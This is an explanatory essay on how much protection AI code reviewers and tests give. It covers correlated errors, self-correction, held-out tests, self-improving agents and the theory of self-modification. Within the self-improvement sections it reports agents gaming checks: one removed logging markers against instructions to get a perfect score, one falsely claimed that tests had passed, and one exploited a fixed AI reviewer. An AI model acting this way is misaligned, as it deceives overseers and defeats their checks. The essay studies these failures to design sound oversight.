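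## How much protection do two reviewers give if they make the same mistakes?

Two reviewers who each miss 30% of bad changes can together miss anywhere from 0% to 30% of them. A bad change gets past the pair only if both miss it, so the result depends on how much their misses overlap. If a miss by one reviewer doesn't make a miss by the other more or less likely, the pair misses 9%, the product of the two miss rates. If the reviewers have correlated errors, meaning they tend to miss the same changes, the pair misses more than 9%.

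### Why miss rates don't multiply

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) studies programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so the programs tend to fail on the same inputs even if the teams never communicate. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to methods of finding faults, including code review.

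Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that a reviewer misses a fault of type *x*. Suppose two reviewers of the same kind, such as two fresh sessions of one model, look at a change separately. They both miss a fault of type *x* with probability *q*(*x*)². Averaged over the faults that occur,

share missed by both = mean of *q*² = (mean of *q*)² + variance of *q*.

The variance is the average squared distance of *q* from its mean. It is zero if every fault is equally hard to notice. Otherwise it is positive, and two reviewers of the same kind miss more faults than you would expect from multiplying their miss rates.

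Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to two different methods. If reviewer A misses a fault with probability *q*<sub>A</sub> and reviewer B with probability *q*<sub>B</sub>, then

share missed by both = (mean of *q*<sub>A</sub>) × (mean of *q*<sub>B</sub>) + covariance of *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub>.

The covariance is positive if the same faults tend to be hard for both reviewers. If faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independent reviewers would.

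Take 100 flawed changes and reviewers who each miss 30 of them:

| Pair of reviewers | Missed by both in the first 50 changes | Missed by both in the other 50 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each misses 30% of both halves | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Both miss 5% of the first half and 55% of the other | 0.1 | 15.1 | about 15 |
| One misses 5% and then 55%, the other 55% and then 5% | 1.4 | 1.4 | about 3 |

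In the middle row, 27 or 28 of the 30 changes that the first reviewer misses come from the hard half, so the second reviewer misses about half of them rather than 30%. Three reviewers of this kind would together miss about eight flawed changes, compared with fewer than three for three independent reviewers.

In the extreme case, a model always gives the same verdict on the same change, so *q* is either 0 or 1. A second session then adds no protection, and all 30 changes get through. Claude Opus 5.5 may have come close to this in Shen's experiment.

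Multiplying failure rates can give a much larger error when failures are rare. In an invented example from *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), the average program fails on 0.58% of inputs, all of them within the hardest 1%. Multiplying the rates for two such programs suggests that both will fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.37%, which is 110 times as many.

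Two reviewers who make the same mistakes wrongly block fewer good changes than two who err independently. Suppose either reviewer can block a change, and each wrongly rejects 5% of 900 good ones. Together they block 45 good changes if they always object to the same ones, but about 88 if their objections are independent. A more varied pair may therefore catch more faults but also reject more good work.

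The formulas also imply that if two sessions of A would miss as many faults as two sessions of B, one session of each will miss no more than either pair, even if A and B share many errors. But if A is clearly better than B, two sessions of A may miss fewer faults than one session of each.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of the same program without discussing it. The program reads simulated radar reflections and determines whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with those of a separate program that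 they trusted.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. Yet on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot one of the two angles that three points on a straight line can form. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities, so the students can't simply have picked them up from the same teacher.

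The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming, in which several separately written programs run side by side and the majority answer is used. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several former students objected that the programs were small classroom exercises, that the testing was inadequate, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiment had found very few identical faults.

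In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also pointed out that programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look different in the code, so counting identical faults doesn't test whether failures are independent. This argument is convincing, though the reply is one side's account. A later NASA experiment used 20 programs, and its team, which included one of the critics, also rejected independence.

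Redundancy still helped a lot. According to the figures in the reply, a single program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. *Modelling software design diversity* adds that these are averages, and that some single programs were more reliable than some groups of three.

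The pattern seems to hold for code written by AI agents too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found correlated faults in the agents' programs, but majority voting still made the results more reliable on average.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

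| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice among wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by about seven percentage points on HuggingFace and two on Helm. These estimates account for accuracy and, on HuggingFace, other features such as size and architecture. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers more often by about 13 points on Helm and five on HuggingFace. A team that pairs the best models from two developers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

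Models from different companies can also be very similar. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Some of this agreement may have causes other than a shared blind spot. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and strong models may be better at ruling out the implausible ones. If the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will also appear to share an error.

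Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, grading other models against its answers. The judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own developer. This is close to what happens when a reviewer shares the author's misunderstanding of the cache key and approves the faulty code.

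### Measuring similarity beyond chance

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

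Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, both choose the right answer 81% of the time and the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Independent models score 0, and the maximum is 1. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a confident choice and a near tie count differently.

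Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity affects judging by having nine models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured similarity on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation remained significant after controlling for the accuracy of the model under review, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

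As with self-preference, the higher marks may come from shared mistakes rather than a bias toward familiar work. Either way, switching to a similar model may leave many of the same mistakes undetected.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The difficulty of the questions that strong models still get wrong probably explains little of this trend, because mistakes in the data were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

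### Newer judges from different developers

The models in those two studies are old, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports similar results for newer ones. In its test, models chose the better of two answers from the RewardBench test collection. The errors of leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was only 0.07.

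These correlations, combined with each reviewer's miss rate, give the share of flawed changes that both reviewers miss. If both have miss rate *m* and their errors have correlation *r*, that share is *m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*). With miss rates of 30%, both would miss about 18 of 100 flawed changes at a correlation of 0.42, and about 10 at 0.07.

Adding a weaker reviewer can catch more bad changes than adding another strong one, if its errors overlap less with the first reviewer's. Suppose the first reviewer misses 10% of bad changes. Adding a second that also misses 10%, with an error correlation of 0.42, would leave 4.8% undetected. Adding one that misses 30%, with a correlation of 0.07, would leave 4.0%. These miss rates are invented, and the weaker reviewer may well reject more good changes, but the example shows why a team shouldn't choose the second reviewer by its individual score alone.

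The gap between the two groups of judges may also depend on the task. On a set of safety judgments, Gemini models' errors were hardly more correlated than those of open-weight models (0.32 versus 0.29). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* doesn't identify the cause of the shared errors.

### From multiple-choice questions to code review

Multiple-choice tests could overstate how many misses two code reviewers share. When a question has only three wrong options, models that are guessing often pick the same one, whereas a program can go wrong in countless ways. Models may also have habits specific to the multiple-choice format. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, traced part of the pattern in 24 models' errors to a preference for certain answer letters, which code review doesn't involve. This preference appeared mostly in one very small model.

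A reviewer can catch an error without solving the problem correctly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates how often two models are both wrong from how often they then give the same wrong answer. Suppose a reviewer would fail half of the problems the author fails, and would give the author's wrong answer to 60% of those. If it rejects every answer that differs from its own, it misses 30% of the author's errors (0.5 × 0.6) and catches the other 70%. That 70% includes the 20% of errors (0.5 × 0.4) where the reviewer is also wrong but gives a different answer.

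In real reviews, though, models may miss more of the same mistakes than these tests suggest. The models in Kim's comparison answered separately, while a code reviewer reads the author's solution and perhaps the author's explanation, either of which can lead it to the same mistake. A reviewer may also overlook a mistake it wouldn't have made itself.

The best evidence would come from counting the errors that both reviewers miss in actual reviews. In Song's experiment with 150 planted errors, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 missed 65 of the same ones. Multiplying their miss rates predicts 54 if their misses are independent, so the overlap was larger than expected but far from complete, at least in that pair of reviews. Correlations from multiple-choice tests are a good reason not to assume independence, but a team can't use them to predict how many bad changes two particular reviewers will let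 through.

### Estimating shared misses with planted faults

A team can measure how much protection two reviewers give by having both check the same changes with known faults. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues illustrated the calculation with an experiment on railway signalling software. To find 16 planted faults in two programs, 27 students read the code and 36 ran tests. One fault was missed by 15% of the readers but 94% of the testers, and another by 81% of the readers but 28% of the testers.

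On average, a reader missed 43% of the faults. If two readers' misses were independent, both would miss 18% of the faults, but Littlewood and colleagues calculated 24% from the results for each fault. A reader and a tester would both miss only 19%, slightly less than the 21% expected if their misses were independent, even though testers on their own missed more faults than readers.

For two models, a team can reuse the test for choosing between reviewers, which includes three pairs of reviews. For each pair, the team should count the faults that both reviews missed and the good changes that at least one review rejected.

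The test needs two fresh sessions of each model because a team can't estimate from one session how often two would miss the same faults. With a single session, every fault is either caught or missed, so *q* looks like 0 or 1 and a second session appears useless. Counting the faults that both sessions missed avoids this mistake.

The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of faults. If two reviewers each miss 30 of 100 faults and share 15 of those misses, that much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the true share that both miss could still be from about 9% to 24%. With 400 faults and 60 shared misses, the range narrows to roughly 12% to 19%. More sessions on the same 100 faults would reduce the effect of luck in individual reviews but wouldn't make those faults more representative.

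Sorting the faults into slips, misunderstandings and missing requirements also helps, because two models might share few slips but nearly all misunderstandings. An average over all faults would then overstate the protection a second reviewer gives on changes where a misunderstanding is likely.

The hardest part of estimating how much two reviewers' errors overlap is finding the right faults to test them on. Artificial faults may be easier to notice than the author's real mistakes. A collection of past mistakes leaves out those that every reviewer, test and user has missed so far, and reviewers' errors overlap most on these. The estimated overlap is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

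## What can tests show that a reviewer's opinion cannot?

A test can show what a changed program does, whatever its author and reviewers believe about it. Two reviewers with the same misunderstanding may approve the same faulty change, but the program will still give a wrong result when someone runs it on an input that exposes the fault. But somebody has to choose that input and know the correct result, and an author who misunderstood the task is likely to struggle with both.

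### Getting new information about a change

A model that rereads its change may reason better the second time, but it gets no new facts. Running the code provides a new fact, the actual result for a particular input. Comparing that result with a known answer shows whether it is right.

A computer-checked proof can cover every possible input, which no set of tests can do for a large program. But it establishes only the property someone wrote down. A proof that the cache always returns what the program last stored under a key would be valid even if users at two companies shared that key.

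Early research on self-correction often failed to distinguish between a model rereading its answer and a model receiving new information. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to correct their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, and the models often failed to improve. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise its own answers helps on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, and after large-scale training for the purpose. It also worked on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those where the model can check parts of the answer separately. The survey identified producing the feedback as the bottleneck.

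Some of the earlier successes relied on information that a real user wouldn't have. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right, and the experimenter tells it which 40 answers are wrong. If it then picks at random among the three remaining options for each, it will get about 13 more right without having found any mistakes itself. Other experiments began with weaker answers than the model could have given, so part of the improvement only brought the answers up to what it could have produced at the start.

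### What newer models gain from a second look

Newer models gain more from rereading, but mainly where an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models revise their own answers with no outside help. In one task, the model had to find true or false values for a set of variables that would make a logical formula true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula. The other tasks included difficult reasoning problems and expert-level questions. These are some of the results, all as shares of the full set of questions:

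| Model and task | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, logical formulas | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, expert questions | 13.5% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
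| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert questions | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

On the expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro spoiled 27% of its right answers (9.3 of 34.2) but still had a net gain of about one percentage point. Like Lu and colleagues, Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning. This is plausible, since *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without special training in reasoning can recover from errors that researchers insert into their reasoning. They often don't, however, as the blind spot for a model's own errors shows.

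The result for logical formulas doesn't really contradict the older research. A model that substitutes the values from its answer into the formula is running a small test by hand, and the outcome doesn't depend on how confident the model was. Across the reasoning benchmark's subtasks, models also gained more where two other models had rated the answers easier to verify (correlation 0.65). The study had no programming tasks, but a model can trace a short function by hand in the same way. For anything longer, running the code is safer.

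### A wrong reading that passes every test

Suppose a team asks an agent to change its own harness to "retry up to three times" when a web request fails. The team means four requests in total, the original and three retries, but the agent thinks it means three in total. The agent writes a loop that stops after three requests, along with the first three tests below. A colleague who has read only the requirement writes the fourth test.

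| Test | Simulated web service | Result the test requires | Agent's code | Correct code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's first | Works at once | Success after 1 request | Passes | Passes |
| Agent's second | Fails twice, then works | Success after 3 requests | Passes | Passes |
| Agent's third | Always fails | Gives up after 3 requests | Passes | Fails |
| Held-out | Fails three times, then works | Success after 4 requests | Fails | Passes |

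All the agent's tests pass, and together they run every line of the new code. A reviewer who sees them may become more confident in the wrong reading. The agent's third test is harmful because it would reject the correct code.

The colleague's test is a held-out test, meaning that the agent can neither see nor edit it. This stops the agent from writing code that handles only the tested cases. But keeping the test hidden doesn't make its expected result correct. If the colleague had also understood "three times" as three requests in all, the hidden test would have passed too. The team therefore needs someone to read the requirement independently, as well as a place for the test that the agent can't reach.

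The agent in the example could write a thousand more tests of the same kind and still miss the fault, because it believes there shouldn't be a fourth request and so would never write a test that expects one. More tests do help when a tester picks inputs at random from all possible inputs and knows every correct result. If a fault affects a share *p* of inputs, the probability that *n* such tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a fault that affects 1% of inputs, that is 37% with 100 tests and 5% with 300.

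### When a model writes tests from the code

A model can also write tests after seeing only the code. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, studied this with eight models and 22,374 versions of short Java and Python programs. For each model, they chose programs for which that model had written tests that all passed. They then changed one line so that the program behaved differently, and asked the model, in a fresh session, to write tests for the new version. The model could see the new code but not the old code or any requirement.

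The average share of tests that passed fell from 100% to 66.5%. Of the 23,977 tests that failed on the changed programs, over 99% passed on the originals and ran the part that had changed. The models had apparently written tests for the program they expected to see. In one case, a program counted the different strings in a list, and the researchers changed it to ignore the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and gave 10 as the expected answer, but the changed program printed 9.

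Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar patterns and often miss what the code does. But a loop that skips the last item looks like a common programming mistake, and a careful human tester might also have expected 10. The code alone doesn't show whether the test caught a mistake or raised a false alarm about an intended change, and the study did not measure how well the tests find faults.

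The effect of harmless edits is easier to interpret. When the researchers renamed variables, added misleading comments or inserted branches that did nothing, the average pass rate fell to 78.9%. Those failures were false alarms, because the programs behaved as before. Some would probably have occurred without any edit, because the researchers had kept only programs where the model's first set of tests all passed, and a second set would not always do as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash went through 2,155 Python programs to produce 100 such sets.

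A test written from the code can also pass when the code is wrong. If the model works out the expected result by following the code, it will copy any fault into the test. In the retry example, a model that read only the loop would reasonably conclude that three requests were correct. It is therefore better to have a separate session write the tests from the requirement before it sees the code.

Coverage, the share of lines or branches that the tests run, doesn't show whether the tests' expected results are right. The agent's three tests cover the whole loop and still enforce the wrong behaviour.

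### A benchmark in place of a proof

A reviewer's opinion is especially weak evidence of whether a change will make an agent better at its work. An added tool may look useful and still confuse the model that has to use it. Instead of relying on opinion, the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for today's agents, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a coding benchmark.

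Their system starts with one agent, which consists of a fixed language model and a program that gives it two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with higher scores and fewer descendants have a better chance, but any agent in the archive can be picked.
2. A model examines the logs of the parent's benchmark attempts, diagnoses a weakness and proposes a new feature.
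3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and implements it in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents in the SWE-bench search go on to a total of 200.
5. The new agent joins the archive with its score, which affects how often the system will pick it as a parent.

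The benchmark score is used mostly to rank agents, not to exclude them. An agent that scores worse than its parent stays in the archive as long as it runs and can edit code. Twice in the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, a version did worse than its parent but had better descendants. A rule that every change must raise the score would have rejected both versions.

The system ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents with another model, and on the benchmark that the search had not used:

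| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with the agent from the SWE-bench search | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent from the Polyglot search | 20.0% | 24.5% |

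Picking the highest-scoring of many versions inflates its score. If 80 identical agents that each solve 20% of tasks on average took a 60-task test, their scores would have a standard deviation of about five percentage points, and the luckiest would typically score about 12 points too high. The 30-point gain on SWE-bench is too large for luck to explain. On Polyglot, the best agent's score fell from 38.0% on the tasks used to select it to 30.7% on the full benchmark, about the drop this effect would produce. The last two rows are better evidence of a general improvement, because the search never used those tasks.

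Even these rows measure only coding. If a change made the agent less careful with confidential files but better at fixing bugs, the agent's score would rise. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeatedly selecting agents on a benchmark that leaves out safety could amplify such problems from one version to the next. They ran all the agents in isolated environments and kept a record of every change.

### A perfect score without the intended repair

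In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the agent itself. When a conversation got very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result instead of using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. An author's statement that the tests passed is therefore only an opinion, and a team should take the result from the software that runs them.

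To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's software add markers to its log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Agents got a higher score for fewer imitations, up to a maximum of 2.

One agent reached 1.67 by detecting and removing some of the invented results. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it did so by removing the markers from the log, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The checker then found no markers in the model's text, although the model could still invent results.

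The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during modification, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. Even with the code hidden, the agent could still edit the program that produced the evidence. A test is protected from the agent that wrote the modification only if that agent also cannot alter the logs and measurements the test relies on. In this case, software outside the agent could have recorded the tool calls.

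### Testing the reviewer against known answers

Many changes have no complete test, so a system may still need a reviewer's judgment. If that reviewer never changes, the system can learn to exploit its weaknesses. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with an AI that writes scientific papers. After a long search against a fixed AI reviewer, the writer got all 75 of its test papers accepted, though the reviewer was right on only about 78% of papers with known decisions.

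Their system improves the reviewer along with the author. Between checkpoints, one reviewer stays fixed, and its verdicts help decide which authors the search favours. At a checkpoint, the system tests that reviewer against rivals on a fixed set of cases with known answers. In one of the coding experiments, the cases were patches that had passed or failed a benchmark's tests. If a rival wins, it replaces the old reviewer, and the system erases every score that depended on the old one, because verdicts made by different standards aren't comparable.

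The comparison penalises small samples. A reviewer with *S* right and *F* wrong verdicts gets the score

5th percentile of the Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution,

which is a cautious estimate of its true accuracy. A rival with 5 out of 5 right scores about 0.61, while one with 45 out of 50 scores about 0.80. The rival with the perfect but short record therefore loses.

In some runs, including those on the DeepSWE coding benchmark, rival reviewers were scored only partly on known answers. A quarter of a rival's score came from rejecting work that the previous reviewer had accepted. This was meant to correct leniency, but some of the accepted work was presumably good, so the rule can also favour a reviewer that rejects too much.

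The best coding agent passed 23 of the 28 DeepSWE tasks that the search had not used (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for an agent from a similar search with a fixed evaluation. On 166 Polyglot tasks, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks. These results are encouraging, but either difference could easily be chance.

It is also doubtful that better reviews produced the better coder. Six of the seven reviewers promoted during the DeepSWE search accepted between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed the tests, and between 89% and 100% of those that passed. By the measure used earlier, their reviews were close to a formality, yet the search found its best coder while such reviewers were in place. Work on the reviewer may instead have improved the coder directly, since 83% of the accepted code edits changed both or changed parts that they shared.

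The last reviewer was much stricter, accepting only 21% of failing patches but also only 35% of passing ones. If 100 of 1,000 changes were bad, a gate with these rates would lower the share of bad changes among those accepted from 10% to about 6%, but it would also reject 585 of the 900 good ones. Such a reviewer may be useful for guiding a search that can produce many more candidates, but few teams would accept it as a gate for ordinary work.

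The known answers also limit what the reviewer can learn. Iacob and colleagues note that reviewers can drift if the set of answers is weak or biased, and that a good set confines them to its own standard. In the DeepSWE experiment, the labels came from the benchmark's tests, so a reviewer that agreed with every label could still accept any fault those tests miss.

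## What if the modification affects the system that does the next review?

A bad change to a reviewer can let through later changes that the old reviewer would have stopped. Bad changes to ordinary software also do harm, but the reviewer still holds the next proposal to the same standard. When a system modifies its reviewer's instructions, tests or weights, it changes that standard, and the new reviewer may not flag this as a problem.

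### Three small steps

Suppose a model scores each proposed change from 0 to 10 and accepts those that score at least 8. The model may also lower this threshold, but only if the new threshold would accept at most five more changes than the current one does out of 100 past changes that proved bad.

| Step | Threshold | Bad changes accepted, of 100 | Increase over the current threshold | Increase over the original threshold |
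| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 8.0 | 10 | – | – |
| 1 | 7.5 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 22 | 4 | 12 |

Every step meets the condition, although a single step from 8 to 6.5 would have failed it. The steps may look like improvements, because a lower threshold also rejects fewer good changes. If 300 of a company's daily proposals were bad, 66 would now get through each day instead of 30.

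Comparing each new threshold with the original one would stop the drift at the second step. But that works only if the model can't modify the comparison. If the model may also propose raising the limit above five, the limit can rise in small steps, just as the threshold fell.

### Proof before every rewrite

The Gödel machine places nearly the strictest possible condition on such a change. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that starts with a program for its ordinary tasks and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software and whatever is known about its environment. A utility function measures what the machine is trying to achieve, such as its expected total reward over its remaining lifetime.

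The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is. Once it finds both, the machine makes the switch. The new program can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The value of leaving the software as it is includes the chance of finding something better later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected total reward from 100 to 110 but end all further searching. If the machine can expect 130 by searching a little longer, it won't make the rewrite. It would judge a change to the threshold the same way, and would have to count how the first loosening would affect every later review.

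The proof is only as good as the axioms and the utility function. If the function counts finished tasks but not leaked data, a rewrite that leaks data can be provably useful. The machine must also ignore every improvement it can't prove useful, however good, which is a serious limitation in practice.

### Why a system can't prove that its own proofs are trustworthy

A machine that replaces its proof searcher has to rely on proofs that don't exist yet. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the general case, in which an agent builds a similar or slightly better version of itself, that version builds another, and so on. The first agent can't check every later decision in advance, so it needs a general reason to trust whatever its successors prove.

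In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that a system that relies on formal proof generally can't justify trusting a modified reviewer with the same proof system by proving that whatever the reviewer proves is true. They called this the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

Let S be the agent's axioms and rules of proof, which must be strong enough for basic arithmetic. The agent takes an action only if S proves that the action is safe, and its successor will do the same. To approve the successor, the agent would like S to prove that whenever S proves an action safe, the action really is safe. Löb's theorem makes this impossible for any useful S. If S proves "if S proves P, then P" for some statement P, then S also proves P itself. The argument goes like this:

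1. Assume that S proves "if S proves P, then P".
2. By a construction of Gödel's, there is a sentence L that is equivalent to "if S proves L, then P".
3. Suppose S proves L. Then S proves "if S proves L, then P". S can also check its own proofs, so it proves "S proves L". Together these give a proof of P.
4. S can carry out step 3 itself, so it proves "if S proves L, then S proves P". With the assumption in step 1, this becomes "if S proves L, then P". That is equivalent to L, so S has now proved L.
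5. Having proved L, S can also prove "S proves L". From these two, S proves P.

Let P be "deleting all customer data is safe". If S proves that any proof of P would be correct, then S already proves that the deletion is safe. The same holds for every other action, so an agent that could prove all its own proofs correct could also prove every action safe, and its approval would not distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

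S can sometimes prove that a weaker set of axioms than its own is trustworthy. But then each successor would have to reason with weaker axioms than the last, which makes this a poor method of self-improvement.

Some researchers have looked for special cases where the obstacle doesn't apply. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) builds on an earlier result that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove some basic properties of their environment. It shows that causal graphs with a specific structure are one such environment. So the obstacle isn't absolute, though a company's software and users are much messier than these graphs. *New report* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2015) presents work on a harder version of the problem, in which the future system is more intelligent than the one that has to approve it.

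A more practical approach is to prove facts about particular programs, since Löb's theorem rules out only a proof of general trust. Engineers do this routinely, and a system could prove that a new version of the cache never mixes up two keys. This seems right for limited changes, but it helps less with a successor that will make many decisions nobody has listed.

Designers can also keep the proof checker outside the part that the system may modify. The system then never has to approve a new checker, but it can't improve the current one either, and any mistakes in the checker stay.

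Today's models approve changes on the basis of tests and opinions, so Löb's theorem doesn't limit them directly. But a reviewer that uses its own judgment to decide whether that judgment is reliable will still tend to confirm its mistakes. Testing the reviewer on cases with known answers can reveal those mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer will judge the next case correctly.

### Judging by present or future goals

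Suppose a reviewer's goal is to let as few bad changes as possible reach users, and someone proposes to replace it with the goal of approving as many changes as possible. Whether this looks like an improvement depends on which goal the reviewer uses to judge it. Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three kinds of idealised agent:

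- **A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by the goals it will have then.** It likes the proposal, because approving everything satisfies the new goal perfectly. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent will change its goals if it can, for instance to a utility function that gives every outcome the highest value.
- **An "ignorant" agent uses its present goals but doesn't consider that the change will make it act differently.** To this agent the proposal makes no difference, so it may accept or reject it.
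- **A "realistic" agent uses its present goals and predicts how it will act after the change.** It expects the new reviewer to approve bad changes, and rejects the proposal.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. A language model has no explicit utility function, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. Still, they suggest a sensible rule for teams, which is to judge a new reviewer by the old standard rather than ask it whether it has improved.

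A team can easily get this rule wrong, as the threshold example shows. The model used its present standard at each step, but by the third step that standard had already been loosened twice. The idealised agent avoids this because its goals stay the same and it looks ahead to the consequences. A team that can't rely on such foresight should keep the original standard on file and compare with that.

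### A gate that has to stay fixed

A reviewer can also get worse by fitting its past cases too closely. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) treats self-modification as a learning problem. A system uses a limited number of examples to choose a predictor from some family, and a modification can enlarge that family.

In the paper's example, the system separates two classes with a polynomial and may raise its degree by one whenever that looks useful. A polynomial of degree 19 can sort any 20 different points on a line correctly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on 20 examples would then be no evidence that the system will classify the next one correctly. The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For these polynomials, the VC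 dimension is the degree plus one.

Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps its guarantee of learning if and only if the VC dimension of everything it could reach by modification has a fixed upper limit. The guarantee is that, with enough examples, the system will probably get close to the best predictor in the family, whatever the distribution of cases. A sequence of modifications can destroy this guarantee even if each one looks useful on its own.

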